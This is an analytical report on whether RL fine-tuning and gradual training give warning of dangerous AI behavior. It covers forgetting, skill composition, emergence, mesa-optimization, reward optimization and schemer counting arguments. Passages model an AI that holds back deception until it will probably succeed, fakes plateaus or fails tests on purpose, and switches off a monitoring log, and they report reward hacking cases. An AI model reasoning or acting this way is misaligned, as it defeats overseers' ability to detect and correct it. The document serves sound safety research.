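Sampling settings affect which answers the tests can find. Both teams generated test answers with top-p sampling at 0.95, which considers only the most likely tokens that together have 95 percent of the probability. They also used a temperature of 0.6, which makes likely tokens even more likely. A model sampled this way can have zero chance of writing an answer that would appear occasionally without these restrictions. In one set of experiments, Yue and colleagues generated training answers at a temperature of 1, so training could encounter and reinforce answers that the coverage tests would rarely show. Failing to find an answer in thousands of attempts also doesn't rule out that the model can produce it. According to Wu and colleagues, after 8,192 failures the success rate could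 still be as high as one in 2,700, at the usual 95 percent confidence level.

### The closest way to solve a task

Evidence about forgetting gives a more direct reason to expect reinforcement learning to stay close to the starting model. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and a 7-billion-weight robot model on picking up a can. They compared supervised fine-tuning with GRPO, which used a success-or-failure reward and no KL penalty. They measured forgetting by testing the language model on unrelated benchmarks, including general knowledge, common sense and programming, and the robot model on opening and closing drawers.

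Reinforcement learning left performance on the old tasks almost unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar performance on the new tasks but caused much more forgetting, especially in mathematics. In the language models, the KL divergence from the original model, measured only on the new task, explained 71 percent of the variation in forgetting.

A small image classifier allowed a more controlled test. The researchers trained it to respond to a handwritten digit with any digit that was also odd or also even, then checked how well it still recognized clothing. KL divergence explained 96 percent of the variation in forgetting, while three measures of weight change explained between 34 and 58 percent. When the researchers chose the training labels that kept the classifier as close as possible to its original outputs, supervised training caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.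 Staying close to the original outputs therefore protected the old skill, and reinforcement learning was one way to do that.

Suppose a model uses correct method A in 30 percent of its answers, correct method B in 10 percent, and a wrong method in the rest. Removing the wrong answers and keeping the ratio of A to B gives 75 percent A and 25 percent B, with a divergence D(new‖original) of 0.92 nats. Supervised training on examples that all use B pushes the model toward 100 percent B, where the divergence is 2.3 nats. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, reinforcement learning with a success-or-failure reward converges to the policy closest to the original among those that always succeed. The proof assumes that any mixture of two available policies is also available, which is not generally true of neural networks. It also uses D(new‖original), while the best predictor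 of forgetting was D(original‖new).

Even the closest successful policy can be far from the original model. If the original model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, the distance is 6.9 nats. When a checker rewards only a rare and harmful action, the closest successful policy always takes that action. The old-task benchmarks in this study mostly measured capabilities, so a model could pass them all and still have learned an unwanted behavior.

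Later evidence suggests that divergence and forgetting are less closely linked than these figures imply. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found that GRPO forgot less and stayed closer to the original model. But across its models, methods and datasets, the correlation between KL divergence and forgetting was only 0.52, and a larger divergence did not always mean more forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues say nobody knows whether their result holds for the largest models.

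### New skills from old ones

Several studies report that reinforcement learning produces new skills, mostly by combining old ones. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) gives a possible reason, which is that the chance of getting every step of a solution right falls exponentially with the number of steps. A model that gets each step right half the time completes a 20-step solution about once in a million attempts. If training on shorter problems raises the success rate per step to 90 percent, the model completes the 20-step solution about 12 percent of the time, even if no successful long solution appeared in training.

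This weakens the reassuring argument that training can't favor a rare, extreme action until the model happens to take it. When the action is made up of smaller ones, the model only has to take the smaller ones during training.

The clearest jumps in performance come from *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), which trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct to write programs that simulate bouncing objects. It then tested the model on feature combinations that were absent from training, such as a box that both rotates and moves. The model's success rate rose from near zero to 60 to 70 percent on several of these combinations. The success rate stayed near zero on different kinds of motion, such as perfectly periodic paths.

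*Composition-RL* (2026) created harder training problems by making the answer to one problem an input to the next. Models trained on two-problem chains did better on three-problem chains than models trained on the separate problems. Their average accuracy was 69 percent, compared with 40 percent, for a model with 4 billion weights, and 78 percent, compared with 58 percent, for one with 30 billion. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) studied a game in which a model combines given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. Trained models handled more numbers than they had seen in training and used expressions with new structures, though some lopsided structures remained difficult.

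These gains depend on what a model can already do. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) found that reinforcement learning produced new strategies only in models that had first learned the component skills. In other models, it amplified existing strategies. According to a theoretical result by Foster and colleagues, summarized in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026), reinforcement learning can in many cases succeed only if the base model already has a reasonable probability of giving good answers. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) identifies separate obstacles that remain even when a model has the right components: extending a procedure to more steps, switching between skills, and using results from much earlier in the solution.

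Most of these studies measured how often the model succeeded in ordinary use, which this report calls behavior. A near-zero starting rate doesn't rule out that the base model could have succeeded given thousands of attempts. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tested capability more directly, using problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some of them became solvable during training. Losses on other problems increasingly hid these gains in the total, so a fall in overall pass@256 is, according to the paper, poor evidence that a model has learned nothing new. Restricting training to the hardest problems raised pass@256 above the base model's level on difficult tests.

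The base model may already have been able to solve some of those newly solved problems. A model that solves a problem once in 300 attempts on average has a 43 percent chance of failing it 256 times in a row. The improvement in total coverage is harder to attribute to luck, because chance should produce losses as well as gains.

Coverage can also rise in ordinary training. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, followed OLMo-2-1B through 13 checkpoints on GSM8K. Pass@1 rose from 58.0 to 61.3 percent and pass@256 from 94.5 to 96.9. They conclude that the knowledge was already in the model, and the high starting coverage supports this. Wu and colleagues, however, found a net loss of coverage for a model of the same family on harder mathematics.

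### What changes inside the model?

Researchers can also look for new capabilities by comparing a model's internal activity before and after training. Bangera and Gupta planted errors in solutions and trained simple classifiers to detect the errors from the model's activity. The classifiers worked about equally well at every checkpoint, so the model had apparently not developed a clearer internal representation of errors. But the activity at the final answer changed enough for a classifier to tell early checkpoints from late ones.

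Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, examined two unwanted behaviors instead of a capability: getting stuck in repetition and sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user believes). They selected the small set of internal units whose activity best distinguished examples of each behavior from other text, then found the few directions that captured most of the variation in that activity. They called a change reweighting if training kept those directions but the model used them more or less often, and rewriting if the directions themselves changed.

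They then trained Llama-3.1-8B to show more or less of each behavior. The directions' overlap with those in the base model averaged 0.939 after direct preference optimization and 0.745 after supervised fine-tuning, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. When preference training followed supervised fine-tuning, the directions did not return to those of the base model.

Wang and colleagues call their preference training "reward optimization", but they used direct preference optimization, which learns from a fixed set of answer pairs and doesn't sample new answers during training. Their experiment therefore doesn't show what ordinary reinforcement learning would do. Shenfeld and colleagues tested another method that learns from fixed pairs, and found that it changed the model's outputs and caused forgetting much as supervised fine-tuning did. Both results can be true, since a model may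 keep the same internal directions while its outputs change a great deal. Even where training does reweight existing mechanisms, this is limited reassurance about safety, because a model can become much more sycophantic by using an inherited mechanism more often.

### New behavior without new capability

The limits on what reinforcement learning can add are most reassuring for difficult abilities. If a model fails a task in thousands of well-designed attempts and lacks the component skills, these studies give little reason to expect a short training run to supply them. But the evidence comes mainly from models with 1 to 32 billion weights, and longer training or feedback from an environment might extend models' abilities further. Yue and colleagues suggest both as ways to get beyond the base model.

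Harmful behavior often needs no new ability. Suppose an agent switches off a monitoring log in one task out of 100,000. A test of 10,000 tasks has a 90 percent chance of missing this behavior entirely. In a training run that samples 10 million tasks, it would occur about 100 times, and if switching off the log tends to raise the reward, training can make it routine. A coverage test with enough attempts would find no new capability, because the original model could already switch off the log.

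## Does gradual training give warning of extreme behavior?

Even if tests miss a rare behavior at first, gradual training might still give warning of it. A dangerous behavior might first appear in a weaker or clumsier form, while people can still notice and correct it. This assumes that small changes in a system's weights bring only small changes in what it can do.

### The clumsy manipulator

Cotra, in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022), considered a powerful neural network trained on a wide variety of tasks with human feedback. She worried that such a system would learn to do whatever earns a high rating, including deceiving its raters. In the post's *Appendices*, she expected this approach to lead to an AI takeover eventually, even if developers test for unintended behaviors and change the training to remove them.

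A reader of the post replied that gradual training might keep a model from becoming a skilled manipulator. Gradient descent follows a nearly continuous path through weight space. If the ability to manipulate people varies continuously along that path, training must produce a clumsy manipulator before a skilled one. The clumsy one fools only careless supervisors. If developers penalize it enough, it gets less reward than a model that never manipulates anyone, so gradient descent moves away from it and never reaches the skilled version.

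Suppose a successful deception earns 1 more unit of reward than honest work and a failed one earns 9 fewer. A model that deceives whenever it can and succeeds half the time averages 4 fewer units per task than an honest model. Deception increases average reward only if it succeeds more than 90 percent of the time, and small steps toward higher reward would not take a model through the wide range of lower success rates, where deception reduces reward.

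The argument depends on people catching a model while its manipulation is still clumsy. That takes deliberate effort, such as setting traps that tempt the model to cheat or bringing in expert supervisors at random. The penalties also have to block every route to skilled manipulation. If a model can acquire the necessary skills without manipulating anyone, it can become a skilled manipulator without being penalized.

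### Steep slopes and learning without weight changes

A continuous function can still be very steep. Suppose a model's chance of succeeding at a task depends on a single weight w as

1/(1 + e^(−10,000w)).

At w = −0.0005 the chance of success is 0.7 percent, and at w = 0.0005 it is 99.3 percent. A single training step of 0.001 can therefore turn a model that nearly always fails into one that nearly always succeeds. Because the chance changes continuously with w, models of middling skill exist between the two, but training may skip them all. In the discussion under Cotra's post, a defender of the argument would be very surprised if one gradient step greatly increased a model's capabilities, but would not rely entirely on the assumption that this won't happen.

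Steep slopes are more plausible for systems that learn without changing their weights, for example by keeping notes. If an agent improves its skill by 0.1 percent in each round of a task, its skill multiplies by about 2.7 over 1,000 rounds. If a small change in the weights raises the improvement to 1 percent a round, its skill multiplies by about 21,000. No real skill grows like this forever, but a modest change in how fast a system learns can have a large effect by the end of a task. An agent that keeps its notes from one task to the next can also become more capable after training has stopped, when there are no gradient steps left to monitor.

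### How a smooth skill can produce a sudden choice

Gradual training also fails to give warning if a system chooses not to use a skill until the skill is good enough. Another reader described how a system could do this. It learns about human psychology, its own training and how to hold a persuasive conversation. Training rewards this knowledge because it helps with honest work, such as clearing up people's misunderstandings of science. The system occasionally considers deceiving its supervisors, but it correctly judges that it would probably fail and stays honest. Its skills keep improving until it judges that deception is worthwhile.

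With the same rewards as before, the expected gain from an attempt that succeeds with probability p is

p × 1 − (1 − p) × 9 = 10p − 9.

| Chance of success | Expected gain over honest work | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −8.0 | Honest |
| 50% | −4.0 | Honest |
| 80% | −1.0 | Honest |
| 89% | −0.1 | Honest |
| 91% | +0.1 | Deceive |
| 95% | +0.5 | Deceive |

When the system's success rate at deception rises from 89 to 91 percent, its skill barely changes, but it goes from never deceiving to deceiving. Tests of behavior would find no deception before then, and the first attempt would come from a system that succeeds 91 percent of the time. Raising the penalty from 9 to 99 moves the threshold to 99 percent, so a heavier penalty delays the first attempt but also makes it more likely to succeed.

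This scenario assumes that the system pursues reward and compares plans, which trained systems may not do. It also assumes that the system chooses consistently. If it instead deceives with probability 1/(1 + e^(−gain/T)), T controls how erratic it is. With T = 1, it tries to deceive in 1.8 percent of cases when its chance of success is 50 percent, and in 27 percent of cases when its chance is 80 percent. Developers would get useful warning, because they would see many clumsy attempts and could penalize them. With T = 0.02, behavior still changes continuously, but attempts practically never happen at an 80 percent chance of success and rise from 0.7 to 99.3 percent of cases as the chance goes from 89 to 91 percent, so developers would get no useful warning.

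A system can also expose itself early by overestimating its chances of deceiving successfully. If it overestimates them by 10 percentage points, it starts deceiving when it really succeeds about 80 percent of the time, so roughly one attempt in five fails. Even a system that judges its chances correctly and succeeds 91 percent of the time has an 85 percent chance of failing at least once in 20 independent attempts. Supervisors therefore have a good chance of catching repeated small deceptions, but if a single deception has irreversible effects, they may not get another chance to catch the system.

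Catching a deception doesn't ensure that training removes the tendency to deceive. If a model is penalized only when its deception is caught, the penalties fit both "never deceive" and "never deceive when you might get caught", much as the CoinRun agent's training fit both getting the coin and going right.

### How abrupt are real changes?

The debate about sudden changes began with comparisons between models of different sizes. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. They said that simply extrapolating from smaller models would not predict such abilities.

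In 2023 Schaeffer and colleagues suggested that emergence is a "mirage" that appears only under nonlinear or discontinuous metrics, as *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) recounts. In the earlier example of a 20-step solution, a score for correct steps would rise steadily as the model got better at single steps, while a score for complete solutions would stay near zero and then climb quickly.

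This is partly good news for safety, because developers who measure the right components can anticipate an ability. But harm often depends on completing the whole task. A break-in that needs 20 correct steps does damage only when all 20 succeed, so the harm rises sharply along with the rate of complete successes.

Some jumps don't depend on the metric. The 2024 paper describes a retrieval problem that, at a given difficulty, a transformer can solve only if it has a minimum number of layers. This is a strong counterexample for comparisons between models, but it doesn't show that abilities can jump during training, because developers normally fix the number of layers before training starts. According to a survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), continuous metrics smooth out some jumps but not others. Models trained with different random seeds sometimes fall into two groups.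 If one group has an ability and the other lacks it, the average over many runs can rise smoothly with model size even though no single run is in between.

Sudden changes also occur within a single training run. The best-known example is grokking, which Power and colleagues reported in 2022 after training small networks on arithmetic problems such as division modulo a prime number. The networks soon answered the training problems perfectly but failed on new ones, and their accuracy on new problems rose sharply only after much more training. In 2023 Nanda and colleagues analyzed a network that had learned modular addition in this way and found that its general method had been forming gradually before the accuracy rose. This gradual change gave warning of the sudden one, but they could measure it only after working out the method.

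*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) found an early shift in how a small model wrote. Before about step 230, the model produced mostly short fragments, and its few correct words were one or two letters long. Between steps 230 and 250, it began to form complete words, and several statistics of the text changed together, in all five runs. The paper argues that because the statistics changed together, the shift is not an artifact of any one metric, though statistics calculated from the same text would tend to move together anyway. Developers who tested this model every 100 steps would have seen it before and after the shift but not during it.

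Fine-tuning can change an output even faster. In *Phantom Transitions in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2026), the probability that a model with 360 million weights assigned to one token rose from 50 to 95 percent in a single step, the ninth of 50. A gap between scores had grown over the earlier steps until it crossed the range where the softmax is most sensitive.

When a model chooses between two tokens, the same increase in the gap between their scores can have very different effects. An increase of 2.9 raises a token's probability from 50 to 95 percent if the gap starts at zero, but only from 0.005 to 0.09 percent if it starts at −10. A reader of the model's answers would almost certainly miss the second change, though someone watching the scores would see the same increase in both cases.

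The study also varied the size of the training steps, trying five learning rates on ten sentences, and found two thresholds. Training needed a minimum strength to change a token's ranking at all, and about six times that strength to concentrate the change in a single step. Gentler training can therefore produce intermediate models that stronger training skips, at least for this kind of change.

A model's overall error on its training data gives poor warning of extreme behavior. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, points out that this error usually falls smoothly even when performance on individual tasks changes abruptly. A change inside the model might precede the change in behavior and give warning, as in grokking, but developers can't count on that. The onset of emergent misalignment may also be abrupt, though the widely spaced checkpoints in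 those experiments make this hard to tell.

These studies show that behavior can change quickly during ordinary training. None of them tested whether a model holds back a skill until it is safe to use, as in the deception example.

### Why researchers expect different things

Jan Kulveit argues in *Continuity Assumptions* (2022) that many disagreements about AI safety come down to whether people expect sudden jumps or steep but continuous change. Those who expect jumps tend to divide AI systems into weak ones, which can neither kill everyone nor help solve alignment, and strong ones, which can do both. On this view, lessons from weak systems don't carry over to strong ones. Those who expect continuous change think there will be systems in between, such as ones that try to deceive people but do it badly. Developers would then probably get more than one try at alignment, and could use already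 aligned systems to help align the next ones.

Kulveit suspects that these expectations come more from how people do mathematics than from observations of the world, so single observations rarely change them. As an example, he cites Paul Christiano's debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky in late 2021, which he thinks made very limited progress on this disagreement beyond Christiano's 2018 essay on how fast AI will advance.

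He proposes that developers monitor a model's performance on a set of deception tasks, called tripwires, throughout training. If the ability to deceive grows continuously, they can see when it starts to grow faster and slow or stop training. This would detect the planner in the earlier table only if the tripwires measured how well it could deceive, because its choices would give no warning until the switch.

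In the comments, a critic imagined a system that progresses continuously from the level of a preschooler to superintelligence in 24 hours, and saw no practical difference between this and a jump. Kulveit replied that the developers would still be choosing to continue training, and that with sensible oversight they would stop in time. Another commenter warned that a misaligned system might fake a plateau at about human level until it was far stronger. Continuity is therefore useful only if people can measure the change accurately and respond before it is over.

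Even slow progress may not be enough, because systems could become dangerous before they can help much with alignment. Kulveit himself says that continuity doesn't solve alignment, and that people could lose control of the world even if individual systems were almost perfectly aligned.

### Loosening the limit in stages

If changes are gradual, developers could loosen their restrictions gradually too. Under one proposal, they would start with a policy they know to be safe, then gradually raise both the allowed KL divergence from it and the amount of work the system does without close supervision. They would test the system at each stage before moving to the next.

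Critics object that a small KL limit may protect against random mistakes but not against optimization, because the danger could lie in a small part of the policy. The earlier calculations support this concern by showing that even a very small divergence can make a rare event far more likely.

If developers run 10,000 independent tests at one stage and see no disaster, they can be 95 percent confident that the disaster rate is below about 0.03 percent under those test conditions. If the rate is just below that level, it could rise to about 0.5 percent in a policy 0.01 nats from the tested one, and to 2.8 percent in a policy 0.1 nats away. These are worst cases, but they show that passing the tests at one stage doesn't guarantee safety at the next.

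If developers measure divergence only from the original policy, raising the limit from 0.1 to 0.2 nats doesn't ensure that the new policy is within 0.1 nats of the one they just tested. The tested policy might differ from the original in how it writes code, and the new one in how it handles money. Developers would therefore also need to limit divergence from the latest tested policy, while keeping the limit from the original so that small changes don't add up to a large one.

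At each stage, developers would need to measure the total divergence over a whole task and check for large changes in single situations, which an average would hide. They would have to test more than the training prompts, and include the tools and stored notes that the system will have in use, because it may learn from them without any change in its weights. For harmful actions they can specify in advance, developers could calculate the probability directly instead of waiting for one to occur. A hundredfold rise in that probability, from one in a billion to one in ten million, would almost certainly not show up in 10,000 samples.

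Developers would also need to measure what the system can do separately from what it tends to do. They could instruct it to deceive a test supervisor and record how often it succeeds, although a system hiding this ability might fail on purpose. If its reasoning is readable, they could look for cases where it considers deception and rejects it only because it might get caught.

Varying the stakes could reveal such a system earlier. The planner in the table stays honest at a 50 percent chance of success because the penalty for failure is 9. If a test makes the penalty appear to be only 0.5, the expected gain from deception becomes 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25, and the planner tries to deceive. Tests that gradually lower the apparent penalty could expose the planner long before its chance of success reaches 90 percent, as long as it doesn't recognize them as tests.

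## Does a system trained by small steps search by small steps?

The planner in the deception example weighed honesty against deception before each choice. Training by small steps doesn't rule out such a system. The small steps are changes to the weights, and the trained system may still compare plans that have almost nothing in common.

A traditional chess program can be tuned by small steps even though it doesn't search by small steps. It looks ahead through millions of positions and scores each one by adding up the values of the pieces. Engineers might tune it by local search, raising the value of a knight from 3.00 to 3.01 and keeping the change if the program wins more games. The program still compares millions of positions during this tuning, and it may find a queen sacrifice that nobody has ever played. Small changes to the piece values barely change its score for any given position,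 but they don't keep its moves close to familiar ones.

Evan Hubinger and colleagues named these two processes in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019). The base optimizer is the process that adjusts the weights, such as gradient descent. A mesa-optimizer is a trained system that itself runs an optimization process when it acts. Engineers wrote the chess program's search by hand, but Hubinger and colleagues argued that gradient descent could produce a search that nobody designed. If it does, the small size of the training steps is little evidence of how widely the trained system searches.

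### Does gradient descent favor search?

Hubinger and colleagues base their argument on compression. Some tasks require complicated behavior, training tends to favor simple solutions, and a search can be a simple way to produce complicated behavior. For example, a delivery robot that makes 10 moves, each in one of four directions, has about a million possible routes. A table of the best route for every possible street map would be vast, but a rule that tries every route and keeps the shortest takes only a few lines of code. *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search* (2022) quotes a stronger version of the argument from John Wentworth, an alignment researcher. He thought a search with a simple objective is so much more compact than a collection of habits for different situations that we can probably rule out the habits.

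The essay disagrees, because a short program can take a huge amount of computing to run. Its extreme example is bogosort, which shuffles a list at random until it is in order. That takes an average of 3.6 million shuffles for 10 items and about 2.4 quintillion for 20. Human programmers like short programs because their own time costs more than the computer's. Gradient descent instead searches for the best approximate solution within a fixed amount of computing. The essay's example is 50 sequential steps with 100 million multiplications in each.

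That budget allows about 5,000 multiplications for each of the robot's million routes. If the robot makes 20 moves, there are about a trillion routes, or about 220 for each multiplication. A network with spare weights would do better to use them to store good driving habits. The essay therefore predicts that training will produce something closer to a bundle of heuristics than a search, though it says nobody really knows which kinds of program gradient descent tends to produce.

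It also allows for exceptions. Randomly generated mazes have few patterns to exploit, so habits don't help much and training may well produce a system that searches. Evolution may have led to search in humans because everything it passes on has to fit into a genome, which favors short descriptions. Current training doesn't have this limit, but future methods might.

Much of the later dispute was about what counts as search. The essay defines it as a process that evaluates several candidates and returns the best. One critic replied that this describes only a crude kind of search. The critic defined search more broadly, as any general method that takes in a problem and returns a good plan, and argued that people facing hard problems spend most of their effort on subproblems and analogies rather than on comparing finished plans. The essay's author answered that highly capable systems of the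 two kinds are hard to tell apart, but that at equal capability, those that compare many candidates seem more likely to fail catastrophically in new situations.

The broader definition matters more for the safety of local training. A system that considers only ten plans can still choose one very unlike anything in its training if its heuristics generate such plans. An exhaustive argmax search is unlikely because it would take so much computation, but that doesn't mean a trained system will stick to familiar actions.

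Engineers can also add a search themselves. AlphaZero, DeepMind's system for chess and Go, examines tens of thousands of positions before each move, guided by a network trained by gradient descent. AlphaStar, which played the strategy game StarCraft at a very high level, also learned by small steps. In a reply to a comment, the essay's author contrasted the two systems, saying that AlphaStar very likely did not compare many possibilities before acting.

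### What would a trained system search for?

Even a system that searches widely might not search for whatever earns the most reward. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner (2022) argues that systems trained by methods that adjust a policy directly, such as proximal policy optimization, usually won't. He calls a system a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers getting reward without finishing the task to finishing the task without getting reward.

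Turner's argument depends on training being local. A reward strengthens the computations that led up to it, rather than entering the network as a goal. If a person presses a button to reward a robot for putting trash in a can, the update strengthens whatever recognized the trash and steered the robot toward the can. If the robot's choices had nothing to do with the button, the update doesn't make the button a goal. Turner also suggests that training extends existing patterns more easily than it creates new ones, so an animal that already runs from wolves can quickly learn to run from bears. He connects this to the neural tangent kernel, which describes how a training step on one input carries over to others.

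Some theorems guarantee that reinforcement learning ends with the policy that earns the most reward. But Turner points out that they assume conditions real training doesn't meet, such as trying every action in every situation. A real robot that did this would soon destroy itself. He accepts that AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximizes expected reward with unlimited computing power, would seize control of its reward, but he denies that real systems approach AIXI as they improve.

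Turner argues, contrary to what many people assume, that selecting for high reward need not produce systems that want reward. Evolution selected for passing on genes, yet most people don't make that their aim. Selecting for reward selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies it in training. If the goal in training is always the only red object, a system that seeks red objects earns as much reward as one that seeks reward. The CoinRun agent that ran past its coin shows what can happen when training doesn't separate such aims.

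One commenter agrees that gradient descent is imperfect but argues that the conclusion still holds, because gradient descent moves toward policies that earn more reward. A system that understands its situation well will tend to earn more by aiming for reward than by aiming to complete the task, because real rewards are never perfect. Suppose 5 of 100 programming tasks are too hard to solve honestly but have tests that accept a cheat. A system that only tries to do the tasks earns 95, and one that does whatever passes the tests earns 100. Gradient descent can act on that difference even if the system never finds a reward button.

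The critic also thought Turner's reasoning would rule out changes that training does produce. If training could only strengthen patterns a model already uses, a language model that began with simple word statistics should never have started to represent what words mean.

Turner responded that an agent influences the experiences it learns from. He imagined an agent trained by past rewards to seek raspberries, which give a reward of 1, and a maze containing a blueberry worth 100. If the agent foresees that eating the blueberry would make it seek blueberries in future, it can stay out of the maze, so it is never trained to want the blueberry. Another commenter replied that an agent able to predict this would also predict the larger reward and go in. Who is right depends on whether the agent scores its plans by total predicted reward, in which case it goes in, or by the number of raspberries,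 in which case it stays out.

Turner's argument about whether systems come to want reward for its own sake holds up fairly well. The programming example shows that training can favor cheating, but not whether the system learns to want reward or only to pass tests. This is limited comfort for safety, though, because a system that doesn't pursue reward may pursue something else that people don't want. One of Turner's critics compared this to a rocket aimed at the Moon. A faulty navigation system may make the rocket miss, but that doesn't make it likely to land on Mars.

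Turner later revised part of his view in *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*. Language models are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so reinforcement learning could strengthen thoughts about reward that are already there. He now considers reward optimization more likely than he did in 2022, but he still doesn't expect it to arise spontaneously. He thinks nearly all observed reward hacking is specification gaming, in which a model finds an unintended solution, such as writing the expected test results directly into a program. He cites an experiment in which Anthropic tried to nudge its model Claude, step by step, toward rewriting its own reward function. By his count, Claude did so in 8 of 33,000 trials.

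Commenters found the distinction less clear. One described a model that was told to minimize a function's running time and overwrote the timer to return zero. Another thought that models like OpenAI's o3 "want", in a weak sense, to solve the task, and will sometimes try to solve it in strange new ways that training never explicitly rewarded. This commenter doubted that o3 would short-circuit its reward if it could, but expected that a strong enough drive to solve the task would cause many of the same dangers.

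### Counting possible goals

A second argument about what systems will want is based on the number of possible goals. In a report on scheming, the researcher Joe Carlsmith considers schemers, AI systems that behave well in training in order to pursue other goals later. Almost any goal could lead a system to scheme, whereas a system that isn't scheming needs benign motives. On this counting argument, training is likely to produce a schemer because there are more possible schemers than non-schemers.

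In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) reply that the same reasoning would predict that neural networks never work on new data. There are about 10³⁰ ways to sort 100 new photographs into cats and dogs, and only one is entirely right. A large network could fit its training photographs and still give any of these answers on the new ones, yet trained networks get most new photographs right. The result depends on which solutions gradient descent tends to reach, which a simple count doesn't measure.

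A related argument is that gradient descent is more likely to produce short chains of computation than long ones. In a network with 40 layers, a chain that needs 20 consecutive layers can start at any of 21 layers, while one that needs all 40 can start only at the first. More settings of the weights therefore produce the shorter chain. A schemer has to start from an unrelated goal, work out that good behavior will serve it, and then behave well, which takes more steps than just behaving well. This is a reason to expect fewer schemers, but it applies to what a network computes in one pass, and a model that reasons in writing can spread the extra steps over many passes.

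Critics made two replies to Belrose and Pope. The first was that deep learning works on new data because researchers spent decades selecting methods that do. Nobody has a comparable record of selecting methods that produce good goals in highly capable systems, so success with photographs is weak evidence about goals. The second was that the count should give simple programs more weight. It might then favor a general search procedure that takes a goal as input, since one procedure can serve many goals. But this reply relies on the compression argument again, so it faces the same doubt about whether search is useful enough to justify the computation it needs.

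D'Amour and colleagues trained image classifiers that agreed closely on ordinary photographs but not on pixelated ones. This suggests how both sides could be partly right, since gradient descent can produce reliable behavior on inputs like the training data while leaving much of the behavior on other inputs to chance.

### Do Yudkowsky and Soares answer the point?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that advanced AI would probably end in human extinction. Their case doesn't require large training steps or an exhaustive search. In the book's online supplement (*Resources for Chapter 3*), they say that an AI "wants" something if it reliably steers the world toward certain outcomes, anticipating obstacles and adapting as circumstances change. A bundle of heuristics could meet that definition as well as an explicit planner. They expect that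 building AIs that can do sufficiently impressive things will tend to produce this behavior.

This answers the objection that real systems don't run an argmax search, but it leaves open what small steps will teach a system to steer toward. According to *Resources for Chapter 4*, the book takes up that question in its chapter "You Don't Get What You Train For", which also discusses how gradient descent differs from natural selection. Part of the book's answer is that there are many ways to perform well in training. If this argument only counts possible goals, Belrose and Pope's objection applies to it. Cases such as CoinRun, where researchers saw a system learn the wrong aim, make the argument stronger.

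Yudkowsky and Soares also compare training to evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes but produced people who use contraception. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent* argues that dog breeding is a better comparison. Breeders selected dogs for good behavior in the homes and fields where they lived, and largely succeeded. Other critics add that evolution shapes a genome, and each person then has to learn from scratch, while gradient descent adjusts the finished system directly. These are good reasons to expect closer control during training, but breeding also shows the limits of that control, because a dog that behaves well at home may not behave well somewhere very different.

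### Do current models plan?

The essay on inner search assumed a fixed amount of computation for each decision. Reasoning models have loosened that limit by writing out long chains of reasoning before they answer or act, with each token taking another pass through the network. At the essay's figure of 50 steps per pass, 10,000 tokens allow 500,000 sequential steps. The model can propose a plan, look for flaws and try another, keeping its notes in the text. This makes search much more practical than it was for the networks the essay considered, although a long chain of reasoning doesn't always contain a real comparison of plans.

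There is also evidence of planning within a single pass through a network. In 2024, Erik Jenner and colleagues studied the network of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modeled on AlphaZero, with its usual search switched off. A simple classifier could use the network's internal activity to predict the best move two turns ahead with 92 percent accuracy in positions with one clearly best line of play. In the comments on the essay about inner search, its author had doubted that AlphaZero's network would search on its own. The result shows that gradient descent can produce some planning that nobody programmed, although looking a few moves ahead is far from comparing every possible game.

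Anthropic researchers reported a similar finding in the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025. When the model wrote a rhyming couplet, its internal activity represented possible rhymes, such as "rabbit", before it began the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line that ended in another rhyme. It had apparently chosen the last word first and then written a line that led to it. This is a modest kind of planning and doesn't imply that the model has lasting goals.

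Other researchers have shown that small transformers can learn to run steps of gradient descent as they process their input. One skeptic of learned search conceded that this refuted his claim that it would be extremely hard for networks to implement an optimization algorithm, but he still doubted that such algorithms produce most of a trained model's output. Gradient descent is a local search, so these transformers search by small steps. Other systems trained by small steps may instead leap between distant plans, or do neither.

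A system that runs even a modest search at every step can end up far from its usual behavior. An agent might draw 10 options from a trusted policy at each step and take the one it rates highest. This makes any single choice at most 10 times as likely as before, but over 20 steps a particular sequence of choices can become up to 10²⁰ times as likely, and the total divergence from the trusted policy is about 28 nats. A KL penalty during training doesn't limit this if engineers add the search afterwards. If the model searches in its own written reasoning, the penalty applies to those tokens, but only in situations that came up in training.
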